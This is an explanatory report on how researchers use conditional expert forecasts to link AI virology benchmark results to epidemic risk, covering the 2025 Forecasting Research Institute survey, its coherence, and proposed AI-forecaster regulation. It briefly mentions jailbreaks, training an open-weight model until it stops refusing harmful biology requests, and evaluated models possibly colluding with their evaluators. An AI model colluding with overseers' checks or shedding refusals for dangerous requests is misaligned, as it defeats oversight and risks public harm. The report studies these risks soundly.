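# Conditional forecasts linking AI benchmark results to expert estimates of misuse risk

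## What a conditional risk forecast is and why it is asked for

A conditional risk forecast is an estimate of how likely some harm is, assuming a stated event has happened first. Researchers who study catastrophic misuse of AI use these forecasts to link test scores to danger. They ask specialists and skilled forecasters for the probability of a harm such as a large human-caused epidemic, then for the same probability if AI models have reached a given score on a test of laboratory knowledge. The difference between the two answers is a rough measure of how much the score would worry them.

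### The gap between a score and a risk

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare one model with another. It measures what a model can do under test conditions, but a regulator, or a company deciding whether to release a model, needs to know the probability that the release will lead to serious harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, complain that developers publish capability results without that probability. Their example is the system card, or safety report, for OpenAI's model o1, which lists many measurements of biological capability but does not translate them into real-world risk. They write that capabilities are "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* likewise argues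 that a worrying result on a biology test does not show how far the overall risk of an attack has risen.

For most hazards, records show how a measurement relates to risk. An insurer, for example, can count the accidents among drivers of different ages. But no one has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack that killed people on a large scale, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk* gives this as the reason informed people still disagree about the danger. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), writing in *2025 in Review* for SecureBio, a pandemic prevention organisation that makes several of the leading biology benchmarks, also call it "an open question" how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk.

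Expert judgement is the usual substitute when there are too few records to estimate a risk. Murray and colleagues give the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert elicitation (the structured collection of numerical judgements from specialists) to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. If the question is conditional, forecasters can also answer it before anyone knows the test result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that Active Site, a nonprofit that ran a laboratory trial with novices, wanted forecasts for this reason. It hoped to record, before the results were known, how each possible result would change people's estimates of biological risk.

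### The numbers and the people who give them

The baseline forecast is the probability that a forecaster gives to the harm without assuming anything about future test results. The conditional forecast is the probability they give when they assume a stated result, called the condition. The risk multiplier is the conditional forecast divided by the baseline. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey in which the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which gives a risk multiplier of five.

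Such surveys usually include both experts and superforecasters. Experts have professional knowledge of the field, such as laboratory biologists or biosecurity researchers, and should better understand what the test result means in a laboratory. Superforecasters are generalists whose forecasts in past tournaments, often on geopolitics, were scored and found accurate. They may know little virology, but they have more practice at making numerical forecasts of uncertain events.

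### The Virology Capabilities Test

The troubleshooting test in that survey is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the makers recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was just under six years) and collected problems from their laboratory work. SecureBio counts 68 contributors and more than 500 submitted questions, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts the number of virologists at 57. Other experts reviewed and edited each question under double-blind conditions. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using a search engine, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer.

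That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. A typical question describes an experiment, often with a picture of the result, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions were meant to test tacit knowledge, which colleagues pass on in the lab and which seldom appears in textbooks. SecureBio chose dual-use methods, meaning ones that can serve both vaccine research and weapons work. It left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

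SecureBio gave virologists only questions from the areas they had named as their own. They had internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, and averaged 22.1%. This looks low for specialists. SecureBio's explanation is that each correct answer reflects a consensus that a few virologists reached after review, and that a single virologist often misses it. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in the spring of 2025. Since the virologists saw only selected questions, it is fairer to compare o3 with each of them on the questions that person answered, and there o3 beat 94% of them. In mid-2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* put a newer OpenAI model at about 54%, above every expert tested.

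Researchers kept using the VCT partly because models still had room to improve on it. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that two of three common biology tests were largely saturated, and that the VCT was the exception.

The survey asked forecasters to assume that AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists, rather than the 22.1% average. A team can pool specialities, as laboratories do when an experiment fails. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls that doctoral students would carry pictures of their cells and gels from one colleague to the next. The team comparison therefore tests a model against shared knowledge rather than one person's. A team is also harder to match than an individual, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google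 released in February 2024, had already passed the median individual expert.

The VCT tests answers to questions and involves no laboratory work, whichever human comparison one picks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as measuring relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that a high score does not establish an ability to carry out a whole experiment. AI Frontiers generalises further, calling the score "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability". Forecasters who answer the conditional question have to take some position on how well the score reflects practical ability, usually without stating it.

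### A rule that binds one person's numbers

Take a single forecaster, Ada, whose baseline is 0.3% and whose conditional forecast is 1.5%. Either the condition comes true or it does not, so her baseline has to be an average of the risk in the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is:

baseline = P(condition) × risk if met + P(no condition) × risk if not met

Here P(condition) is the probability that the condition comes true. A risk cannot be negative, so the part of Ada's baseline that comes from the condition, P(condition) × 1.5%, can be at most the full 0.3%. P(condition) can therefore be at most 20%. More generally, if the multiplier is *m*, the probability of the condition can be at most 1/*m*.

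Even 20% is hard to defend, because the condition would then account for the entire baseline and the risk without it would be zero, yet a laboratory could leak a pathogen without help from AI. Suppose instead that Ada gives the condition a 10% chance. It then contributes 0.15 percentage points to her baseline. The other 0.15 points come from the remaining 90% of cases, so the risk without the condition is about 0.17% (0.15 divided by 0.9). Her multiplier is still five, but she thinks the epidemic is nine times as likely with the condition as without it. The multiplier is smaller than this ratio because the baseline already includes cases in which the condition comes true.

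The multiplier can badly understate how much the condition raises the risk. Suppose a forecaster agrees with Ada that the risk is 1.5% with the condition and 0.17% without it, but is 90% sure that AI will match the team. The forecaster's baseline is then about 1.37%, and the multiplier is only 1.1. A small multiplier can therefore mean either that a forecaster thinks the ability is harmless, or that they expect it and have already included the danger in their baseline. To tell which, researchers also have to ask forecasters for P(condition).

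The date in the condition matters for the same reason. The 2025 survey asked about an epidemic in 2028, supposing that the test took place in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster could be nearly certain that AI would match the team someday and still think it unlikely to do so in a test held that quarter.

### Why group medians can break the rule

Surveys mostly publish the median, or middle, answer to each question. Each coherent person's answers follow the rule, but the medians may not, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. In the example below, Ada and two invented colleagues each follow the rule.

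| | Chance of the condition | Risk if met | Risk if not met | Baseline | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% | 5 |
| Ben | 50% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| Carla | 40% | 3% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2 |
| Median of each column | 40% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 0.3% | 2 |

The medians match the survey's 0.3% and 1.5%, and the median chance of the condition is 40%. No single person could consistently hold all three numbers, because the first two limit the chance of the condition to 20%, but nobody in the group has made a mistake. A survey team that found this pattern would have to check individual answers before concluding that any respondent was inconsistent.

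The last column also shows why comparing medians can mislead. Dividing the median conditional forecast (1.5%) by the median baseline (0.3%) gives five, but the median of the three personal multipliers is two. "The median expert thinks the risk would rise fivefold" may therefore describe very few of the experts, though it is a natural way to report the two medians.

### Evidence and cause

Ada's forecast can be pictured as 10,000 equally likely versions of the year. With her baseline of 0.3%, the epidemic happens in 30 of them. She gives AI a 10% chance of matching the team, so this condition holds in 1,000 versions, and at 1.5% the epidemic happens in 15 of those. The condition therefore holds in half of the versions with an epidemic, but in only a tenth of all versions. That ratio is the multiplier of five, and it does not commit her to the claim that the tested ability would make epidemics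 five times as likely.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With a vertical bar for "given", it reads:

P(condition | epidemic) ÷ P(condition) = P(epidemic | condition) ÷ P(epidemic)

The right-hand side is the risk multiplier. A multiplier of five means the forecaster thinks the condition is five times as likely in worlds where the epidemic happens as it is overall. This relation is symmetric, unlike a causal one.

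One explanation for such a link is that the ability the VCT measures directly helps someone make and release a virus. AI Frontiers makes a similar argument, contrasting a few hundred virologists from top programmes with the hundreds of millions of people who could get similar skills from a chatbot. But a forecaster could reach 1.5% for other reasons. A model that matches the team on virology probably also plans better, writes better code and handles biological design software, and she may fear these abilities instead. Or she might take the result as a sign that AI in general is moving faster than she had thought, leaving less time to build safeguards. Accidents count too, since a human-caused epidemic may begin with a laboratory leak. Almost all the VCT participants whom SecureBio asked expected large productivity gains from a model that matched them, and more virology could mean more accidental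 leaks.

Two forecasters can give the same survey answers while disagreeing about what causes the risk. Suppose Ada believes that AI progress has a 10% chance of being fast and will otherwise be slow. If it is fast, she expects models to match the team and separate tools to raise the risk to 1.5%. If it is slow, she expects neither to happen and the risk to be 0.17%. Her answers will be identical to those of someone who attributes the whole increase to virology troubleshooting ability, but the two would disagree about which policies reduce the risk. For example, SecureBio has supplied developers with lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data, as Mueller and Donoughe describe. If AI progress were fast and such a filter removed only the troubleshooting ability, Ada would expect the risk to stay at 1.5%, while the other forecaster would expect it to fall to about 0.17%.

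A question's wording can lead people to the causal reading. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware *using* a language model, given the hardest test task the model could solve. They told the experts that the group's chance of success without a model was 25%. The question compares having a tool with lacking it, a difference researchers call uplift. The 25% is for a group with no model, so it is not a baseline forecast in the sense above, and the weighted average does not apply to it.

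Parry and colleagues asked for forecasts conditional on a causal result. The trial they asked about randomly assigned novices to work in the laboratory with or without access to language models, so a difference in success between the groups would show how the models affected laboratory skill. When forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with the models and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Forecasters still had to use their judgement to get from novices' skill to the risk of an outbreak, and Parry and colleagues took the rise to mean that respondents saw the trial as a "relevant signal" of risk.

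## The 2025 survey that tied virology test scores to epidemic risk

The figures of 0.3% and 1.5% come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts and how to improve them. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a large human-caused epidemic would be in 2028, and then how likely it would be if large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) had reached various abilities. The thirteen authors include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments gave rise to the term "superforecaster", and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio. On publication in July 2025, the institute called it the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

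TIME reported that the forecasters answered between December 2024 and February 2025. SecureBio published its first VCT results in April 2025, so the forecasters could not look up how close AI models already were to human virologists.

### Who took part

The Institute recruited experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (a network of researchers who design and modify organisms), attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. It also invited superforecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

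Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 (24%) in biosecurity only, and 8 (17%) in laboratory biology only. About three-quarters could therefore draw on their own laboratory research when judging the value of good troubleshooting advice. Most of the experts (78%) had a doctorate, and the most common fields of study were a branch of biology (46%) and medicine (26%).

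The recruitment routes probably brought in experts with different starting points. Someone who works on biosecurity at a think tank has often chosen the subject because it worries them, while a professor who runs a molecular biology laboratory may have thought little about weapons but a lot about why experiments fail. The published medians combine all these experts' answers, so a different mix of experts could have produced different medians. The Institute also chose people mainly for their knowledge of biology, biosecurity or forecasting. The workshop attendees must have followed AI to some degree, but a biologist or a geopolitical forecaster may not have known how fast language models were improving.

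### What they had to forecast

The outcome being forecast was a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It would count even if AI played no part.

The Institute described thirteen possible findings about what language models could do and asked for the probability of the epidemic under each. It told forecasters to suppose that the finding came in the first quarter of 2026, about a year after they answered. The end of that quarter was 21 months before the start of 2028 and 33 months before its end. Forecasters had to consider that, in that time, the ability could spread and someone could misuse it, but companies and governments could also respond.

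Some of the findings were test results, such as AI matching the best virologist team on the VCT or doing well on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Others described what people could do with AI's help. In one pair of scenarios, AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. Because these scenarios assume that the help worked, they remove much of the doubt about whether good test answers would help anyone in a laboratory. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how many people would want to cause an epidemic and whether they could manage the other steps.

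### The answers

The Institute's summary gives these medians for the experts. The last column is a ratio of group medians, not the typical expert's own risk multiplier.

| What the experts assumed | Median risk in 2028 | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches the best virologist team on the VCT | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | about 4.2 |
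| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | about 1.3 |

A yearly risk of 0.3% is about one chance in 333, and 1.5% is about one in 67. If each rate held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. These ten-year figures are only illustrative, since the experts forecast a single year and may expect the risk to change after it.

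The experts' median estimate also rose to 1.5% for several other capabilities, so the VCT result was not uniquely alarming to them. Because the answers were so similar, the experts may not have paid close attention to the details of each scenario. The Institute reports similar results for superforecasters, which suggests that the increase is more than a professional habit of people who work on biosecurity. But the superforecasters' agreement is not fully independent support, because generalists with no background in virology have to learn about the danger largely from what specialists have written.

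Donoughe told TIME that laboratory methods for modifying viruses have existed for a long time, but experiments go wrong, and safety experts have long thought that the difficulty of fixing them holds back terrorist groups. If a chatbot can give the advice that an experienced colleague would give, Donoughe said, the necessary expertise "could become accessible to many, many more people". On this account, high AI scores on the VCT, which tests troubleshooting, suggest that more people could attempt an attack, but not necessarily that AI would help anyone make a more dangerous virus than a skilled virologist already could.

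The Institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around the experts' medians. The interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much individual experts disagree. By one standard method, the interval for 46 people runs from roughly the 16th-lowest answer to the 31st-lowest, which leaves about 30 answers outside it. When Parry and colleagues later asked a new group a similar question about 2028, the median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

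### What safeguards would change

For the two influenza scenarios, the Institute also asked how the risk would change if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. AI developers would have to keep frontier models proprietary, so that outsiders could not download and alter them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it should refuse. Major economies would also require companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids from sequences sent by customers to check both the customers and their orders. TIME noted that no law obliged these companies to screen the sequences first.

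With both sets of safeguards in place, the median forecast in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removed about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points the scenario had added to the baseline. The safeguards also brought the median close to the baseline in the scenario where AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts. The 0.4% forecast assumes both the model safeguards and the screening, so we can't tell from it which of them the experts trusted more.

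The remaining 0.1 points understates the risk that AI still adds, because screening would also stop people who order dangerous DNA without any help from AI, which lowers the baseline risk. If screening cut that baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, a total risk of 0.4% would include 0.2 points due to AI, twice as much as a comparison with the old baseline suggests.

The 0.4% estimate also assumes that governments have passed these rules, and doesn't account for how likely that is. The requirement to keep models proprietary looks especially demanding. In August 2025, a month after the survey came out, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) described how OpenAI researchers had trained gpt-oss, the company's own open-weight model, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. The extra training made gpt-oss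 stop refusing harmful requests, and three other open-weight models did about as well on one of the biology tests. Whether the scenario's rule would have covered gpt-oss depends on how one defines a frontier model, but the experts had in mind safeguards that users can't train away.

### When forecasters expected the condition to be met

The Institute also asked when AI would reach these results. Most experts thought this would likely happen between 2030 and 2040. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the best team on the VCT only after 2030.

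These dates fit the risk forecasts, since a person whose forecasts equal both medians is consistent only if they give AI at most a 20% chance of matching the team. Someone who expects AI to match the team after 2030 would probably put the chance much lower for a test held in early 2026. If they put it at 5%, three-quarters of their baseline risk comes from cases in which AI fails to match the team in that test.

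Models that failed to match a strong team of virologists at troubleshooting in early 2026 could still catch up in 2027, in time to affect the risk in 2028. But people who expected AI to reach that level in the 2030s would have given this possibility little weight. Their baseline was mainly a forecast of the risk in 2028 if AI was still worse than such a team.

### How o3 met it in April 2025

After seeing how much the VCT result would worry the experts, Williams and colleagues ran a baselining study, which gives a test to people to get a human score to compare with the AI's. The Forecasting Research Institute worked with SecureBio to compare the performance of AI models as of April 2025 with the survey's team standard, and found that OpenAI's o3 could already match the top-performing group. The match came two to four months after the forecasters had answered, almost a year before the date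 in the scenario, and more than five years before most of them expected one.

Taking the best of five teams makes the test harder for AI. Even if all five were equally skilled, one would score highest by luck, and the model has to match that score. But five teams is a small sample, and another five might have included a better one. The comparison shows that o3 had reached the level of a strong team on these questions, but not how it would compare with the best team anyone could assemble.

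The Institute presents the missed date as a sign that experts were underestimating what current models could do. TIME attributes it to a poor understanding of how fast AI was progressing. The Institute's explanation fits the record better. When the survey began, Gemini 1.5 Pro had been out for about ten months and already outperformed the median individual virologist. Most of the progress that forecasters were trying to predict had therefore already happened, and one who knew this would have had to estimate only how long AI would take to get from the level of a typical virologist to that of the best team.

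Some forecasters may also have expected too much of the virologists. The baselining study came after the survey, so they presumably had no measured team score, and few people would guess that individual virologists averaged only 22.1%. A forecaster who imagined a good team scoring 80% would have set a standard that even the 2026 models have not reached. If that person gave a late date, it would reflect overestimating the team as much as a low opinion of AI, and their 1.5% estimate would apply to a much stronger model than o3.

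### From a conditional forecast to a headline

TIME headlined its article "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The reasoning was that the experts had said the risk would be five times as high if AI matched the team, and AI had now done so. But the experts gave the 1.5% forecast for a hypothetical case that most of them thought was years away, not for today's AI. The headline is accurate only if they would raise their baseline to the conditional forecast once the condition came true and nothing else relevant had changed. This report calls that updating as stated. The Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they had raised their estimates.

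The article also opened by comparing the present risk with the risk a year earlier. The survey contains no such comparison, since both of its figures are for 2028 and differ only in what the forecaster assumes. TIME introduced the April results as a victory over PhD-level virologists, which describes SecureBio's comparison with individuals. Only the separate comparison with teams tested the survey's condition.

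Josh Rosenberg, the Institute's chief executive and a co-author of the study, was more cautious, telling TIME that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk" of a human-caused epidemic. TIME also warned that very rare events are hard to forecast, and that the forecasters had been wrong about AI progress.

The early date also makes it harder to apply the forecast to the present. The experts had imagined a result in early 2026, and o3 arrived almost a year sooner. The ability therefore has more time to spread before 2028, including to models that anyone can download, but developers and governments also have more time to prepare. An expert who stood by every earlier judgement could still reasonably adjust the 1.5% in either direction.

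### The long-form questions

The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. These require the model to write its own answer, whereas AI Frontiers describes the VCT as multiple-choice. A written answer is closer to what a person seeking help would receive, but it is harder to mark because a grader must judge how much of it is correct and useful.

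The Institute words this claim more cautiously than its claim about the VCT. Its summary directly compares o3 with the teams on the VCT, but not on the long-form questions. Results from a similar test make the claim plausible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports results on Gryphon Free Response, a set of free-response biology questions. The ordinary version of gpt-oss mostly refused to answer them, but after OpenAI researchers trained it with a web browser and data collected from experts in the field, it scored above the human experts. The other open-weight models scored similarly, so by the summer of 2025 expert-level written answers were probably not limited to the most advanced proprietary systems. However, the survey's long-form condition may have used different questions or a different standard, so this does not prove that AI had met it.

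Refusals can also make it hard to tell when models reach such a result. A model that declines to answer gets a low score even if it could have answered correctly. If researchers test only the version with safeguards on, they may conclude that a forecast's condition is still far off when a little more training would meet it. The score a determined user could obtain is often more relevant to a forecast about misuse.

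The same experiments showed uneven progress. On a test of debugging laboratory protocols, gpt-oss remained below the human experts even after the additional training. That skill sounds very close to what the VCT tests. This result does not directly contradict the o3 result, since the model and the questions were different, but a forecaster who had heard only about this test would have had reason to think experts were still ahead.

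### VCT scores since o3

The VCT score of OpenAI's models rose by about ten percentage points, to about 54%, between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. The standard set of tests in OpenAI's safety reports included one called Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology. The OpenAI researchers describe the VCT as an updated version of that test, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

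The condition for the team result has a single threshold, so the same 1.5% forecast applies whether a model just matches the best team or scores well above it. To find out whether the extra ten points matter, researchers would have to ask forecasters about a higher score.

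## The view that conditional forecasts can serve as provisional evidence of risk

Companies and governments have to decide which AI models to release, and with what safeguards, before anyone can measure the harm those models do. In June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions this order and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. The people who made these decisions had to estimate the danger, whether or not they wrote the estimate down.

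Supporters of conditional forecasts want experts' estimates of misuse risk put in writing. They need only claim that the median estimate is good enough to act on until better evidence arrives, even if it is less reliable than accident records.

### Acting before there is an attack

Many safety policies call for a safeguard once a model has shown a particular ability. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access to any model that can help a novice make a weapon. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck objects that such a rule can take effect too late. The abilities researchers test may be poor proxies for danger, and a model may already have become dangerous in a way that nobody measured. Forecasters can allow for both possibilities when they estimate risk, and they can do so before the model exists.

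In April 2026 RAND, a nonprofit policy research organisation, published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasts about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). In it, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that defence planners argue about how likely a particular war or attack is, but prepare for it without waiting to agree. This comparison supports preparing for a risk more than it supports trusting a particular forecast. If officials should prepare for an AI-assisted epidemic whatever its exact probability, it matters less whether the forecast is 0.3% or 1.5%.

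The size of the estimated risk matters more when a safeguard is expensive. In the 2025 survey, safeguards lowered the median estimate of the risk of an epidemic in one influenza scenario from 1.25% to 0.4% a year. Because the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. A government could weigh that benefit against the cost of screening DNA orders and restricting models. If the experts' estimates were ten times too high, the safeguards would prevent at least 85 expected deaths a year, and might no longer look worthwhile. Abaluck also wants forecasts for weighing costs and benefits, but says they have to be accurate.

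### Writing the number down first

According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), Philip Tetlock noticed early on that experts often forecast too vaguely to be held to account. His remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable and set a deadline.

A numerical conditional forecast lets other people check whether a forecaster's later estimates are consistent with it. If a biologist had forecast a 1.5% risk once an AI matched virologists, but still gave 0.3% after o3 did so, others could ask why. There might be a good explanation, such as new safeguards or doubts about the test. A biologist who had only warned in early 2025 that better chatbots would be "worrying" could react to o3's virology score in almost any way and remain consistent. The forecasts can also be used to hold companies to their commitments. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards once the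 median forecast passes 1%, and people would notice if it broke that promise.

Harford jokes that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. But people can observe smaller losses, and Harford thinks these may tell us something about the larger risks. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts of this kind through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked how much money victims of cybercrime would report losing to the FBI if AI progress through 2030 turned out slow or rapid. These were the median expert's answers:

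| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The total for 2025 was nearly $21 billion, about twice that of 2022. These forecasts concern misuse, and researchers can compare them with published totals within a few years, which they can't do with a forecast of a rare epidemic. But nobody will know in 2027 which scenario's forecast to compare with the total for 2026, because the two scenarios differ in how far AI has advanced by 2030.

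### Seeing where people disagree

A survey also shows how much informed people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise in which a group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The 22 participants then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates the most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a related method, asking experts to draw simplified networks of informative questions about AI risk.

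A large risk multiplier alone doesn't make a question informative. The participants in the first exercise wanted questions that would change their beliefs the most *in expectation*, which means weighting each possible change by its probability. Ada, the invented forecaster from earlier, gives AI a 10% chance of matching the virologists. If it does, her estimate rises by 1.2 percentage points, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls by about 0.13:

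expected change = 10% × 1.2 + 90% × 0.13 ≈ 0.24 points

If she gave the match only a 1% chance and kept her risk figures of 0.3% and 1.5%, her multiplier would still be five. But the expected change would be about 0.024 points, a tenth as much, because she would almost certainly learn only that the unlikely match had not happened. A researcher who can ask about only a few conditions would do better to choose them by expected change than by the multiplier.

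In LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon, so a government that saw only the 62% estimate might prepare for the wrong kind of event.

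Some prominent critics accept part of this case. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, rejects numerical forecasts of human extinction but calls quantitative forecasting good in general. Arvind Narayanan, one of its two writers, advises LEAP.

### Comparing safeguards

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. They therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how AI progress would differ under different investment or diplomatic strategies. They also want governments to choose concrete triggers for revisiting their plans, such as AI completing, without human help, software projects that last several weeks.

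Their recommendation supports asking conditional questions more than it supports acting on the exact answers. They advise officials to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around", and they say the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. Their subject is the arrival of AGI, which is much broader than misuse. Language models drafted most of the review's text, while the researchers directed the work and checked the claims and citations. They describe the review as a synthesis of existing literature, so their advice to ask conditional questions is a judgement rather than an experimental finding.

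Researchers have made such comparisons for a wider range of risks. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that, without further intervention, 18 of these risks would have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With reasonable, cost-effective safeguards, they thought only five would.

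That is encouraging about safeguards in general, but it gives a regulator little help in choosing one. A risk drops off the list whether it fell from 11% to 9% or from 40% to 5%, so the list doesn't show how much the safeguards reduced it. The safeguards were also assessed together, as they were in the 2025 survey. To find out which measure was worth adopting, researchers would have to ask about each one separately and in combination. Five safeguards make 32 combinations, which is a lot for one expert to assess.

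### Abaluck's plan for a legal trigger

Abaluck proposes that AI models make the forecasts. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, would build several forecasting programs, which Abaluck calls evaluators, on top of frontier models from different sources. The evaluators would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each would separately estimate the probability of dangerous events over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming a company went ahead with its planned research or released a particular model.

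The condition here is a decision that a regulator could allow or forbid. The evaluators would also forecast how unreleased models would score on benchmarks such as virology troubleshooting tests. These forecasts would resolve often enough to show whether the evaluators were accurate.

Abaluck wants each question to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI gives the public general access to a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The harm is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, and it counts only if access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it. Unlike the 2025 survey's question, this wording excludes ordinary laboratory leaks, but someone would have to establish afterwards how much GPT-7 had helped. A forecast on this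 question also wouldn't show how much a ban would achieve, since an attacker without GPT-7 might have used a rival model.

If the forecast risk passed a threshold, the regulator would pause development of frontier models and auditors would examine their safety. Development could resume once the forecast risk *if development resumed* had stayed lower for a fixed period. When evaluators tracked several dangers, the regulator would combine their forecast risks by a rule it had chosen beforehand, perhaps taking the highest.

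Abaluck doesn't settle what level of risk should trigger action. A chance of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly call for immediate action, but lower thresholds need separate analysis. This is a large gap, since most of the disagreement would be over lower figures.

The plan addresses several ways it could fail. Companies might hide dangerous work, so Abaluck proposes fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability. An evaluator built on one company's model might leak a rival's secrets, so evaluators would run in isolation and release only their probabilities and sealed explanations. The models being evaluated might collude with the evaluators, so Abaluck wants a variety of evaluators and would not tell companies which ones the agency used.

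A harder problem is that stopping a release prevents anyone from testing the forecast that led to the decision. If the evaluators give a release a 5% chance of leading to disaster and the regulator stops it, nobody finds out whether 5% was right. Only releases that the evaluators considered safe would provide evidence, and the forecasts with the greatest consequences would go unchecked. The regulator would have to judge the evaluators by their record on benchmark scores, release dates and small security incidents. Abaluck requires the evaluators to prove themselves against human forecasters first, and proposes supplementing them with superforecasters until they perform as well.

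Abaluck also concedes that regulators would ideally want to know how each possible rule would change the risk. A conditional forecast of disaster shows that some action may be necessary but doesn't show which action.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard introduced in its paper *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AIRO also relies on AI forecasters, but without inside access to AI companies.

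The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four AI models. The Institute picks the eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard benchmarks, and takes at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each week, every model does its own web research and submits new probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The Institute then publishes the unweighted median of the four forecasts.

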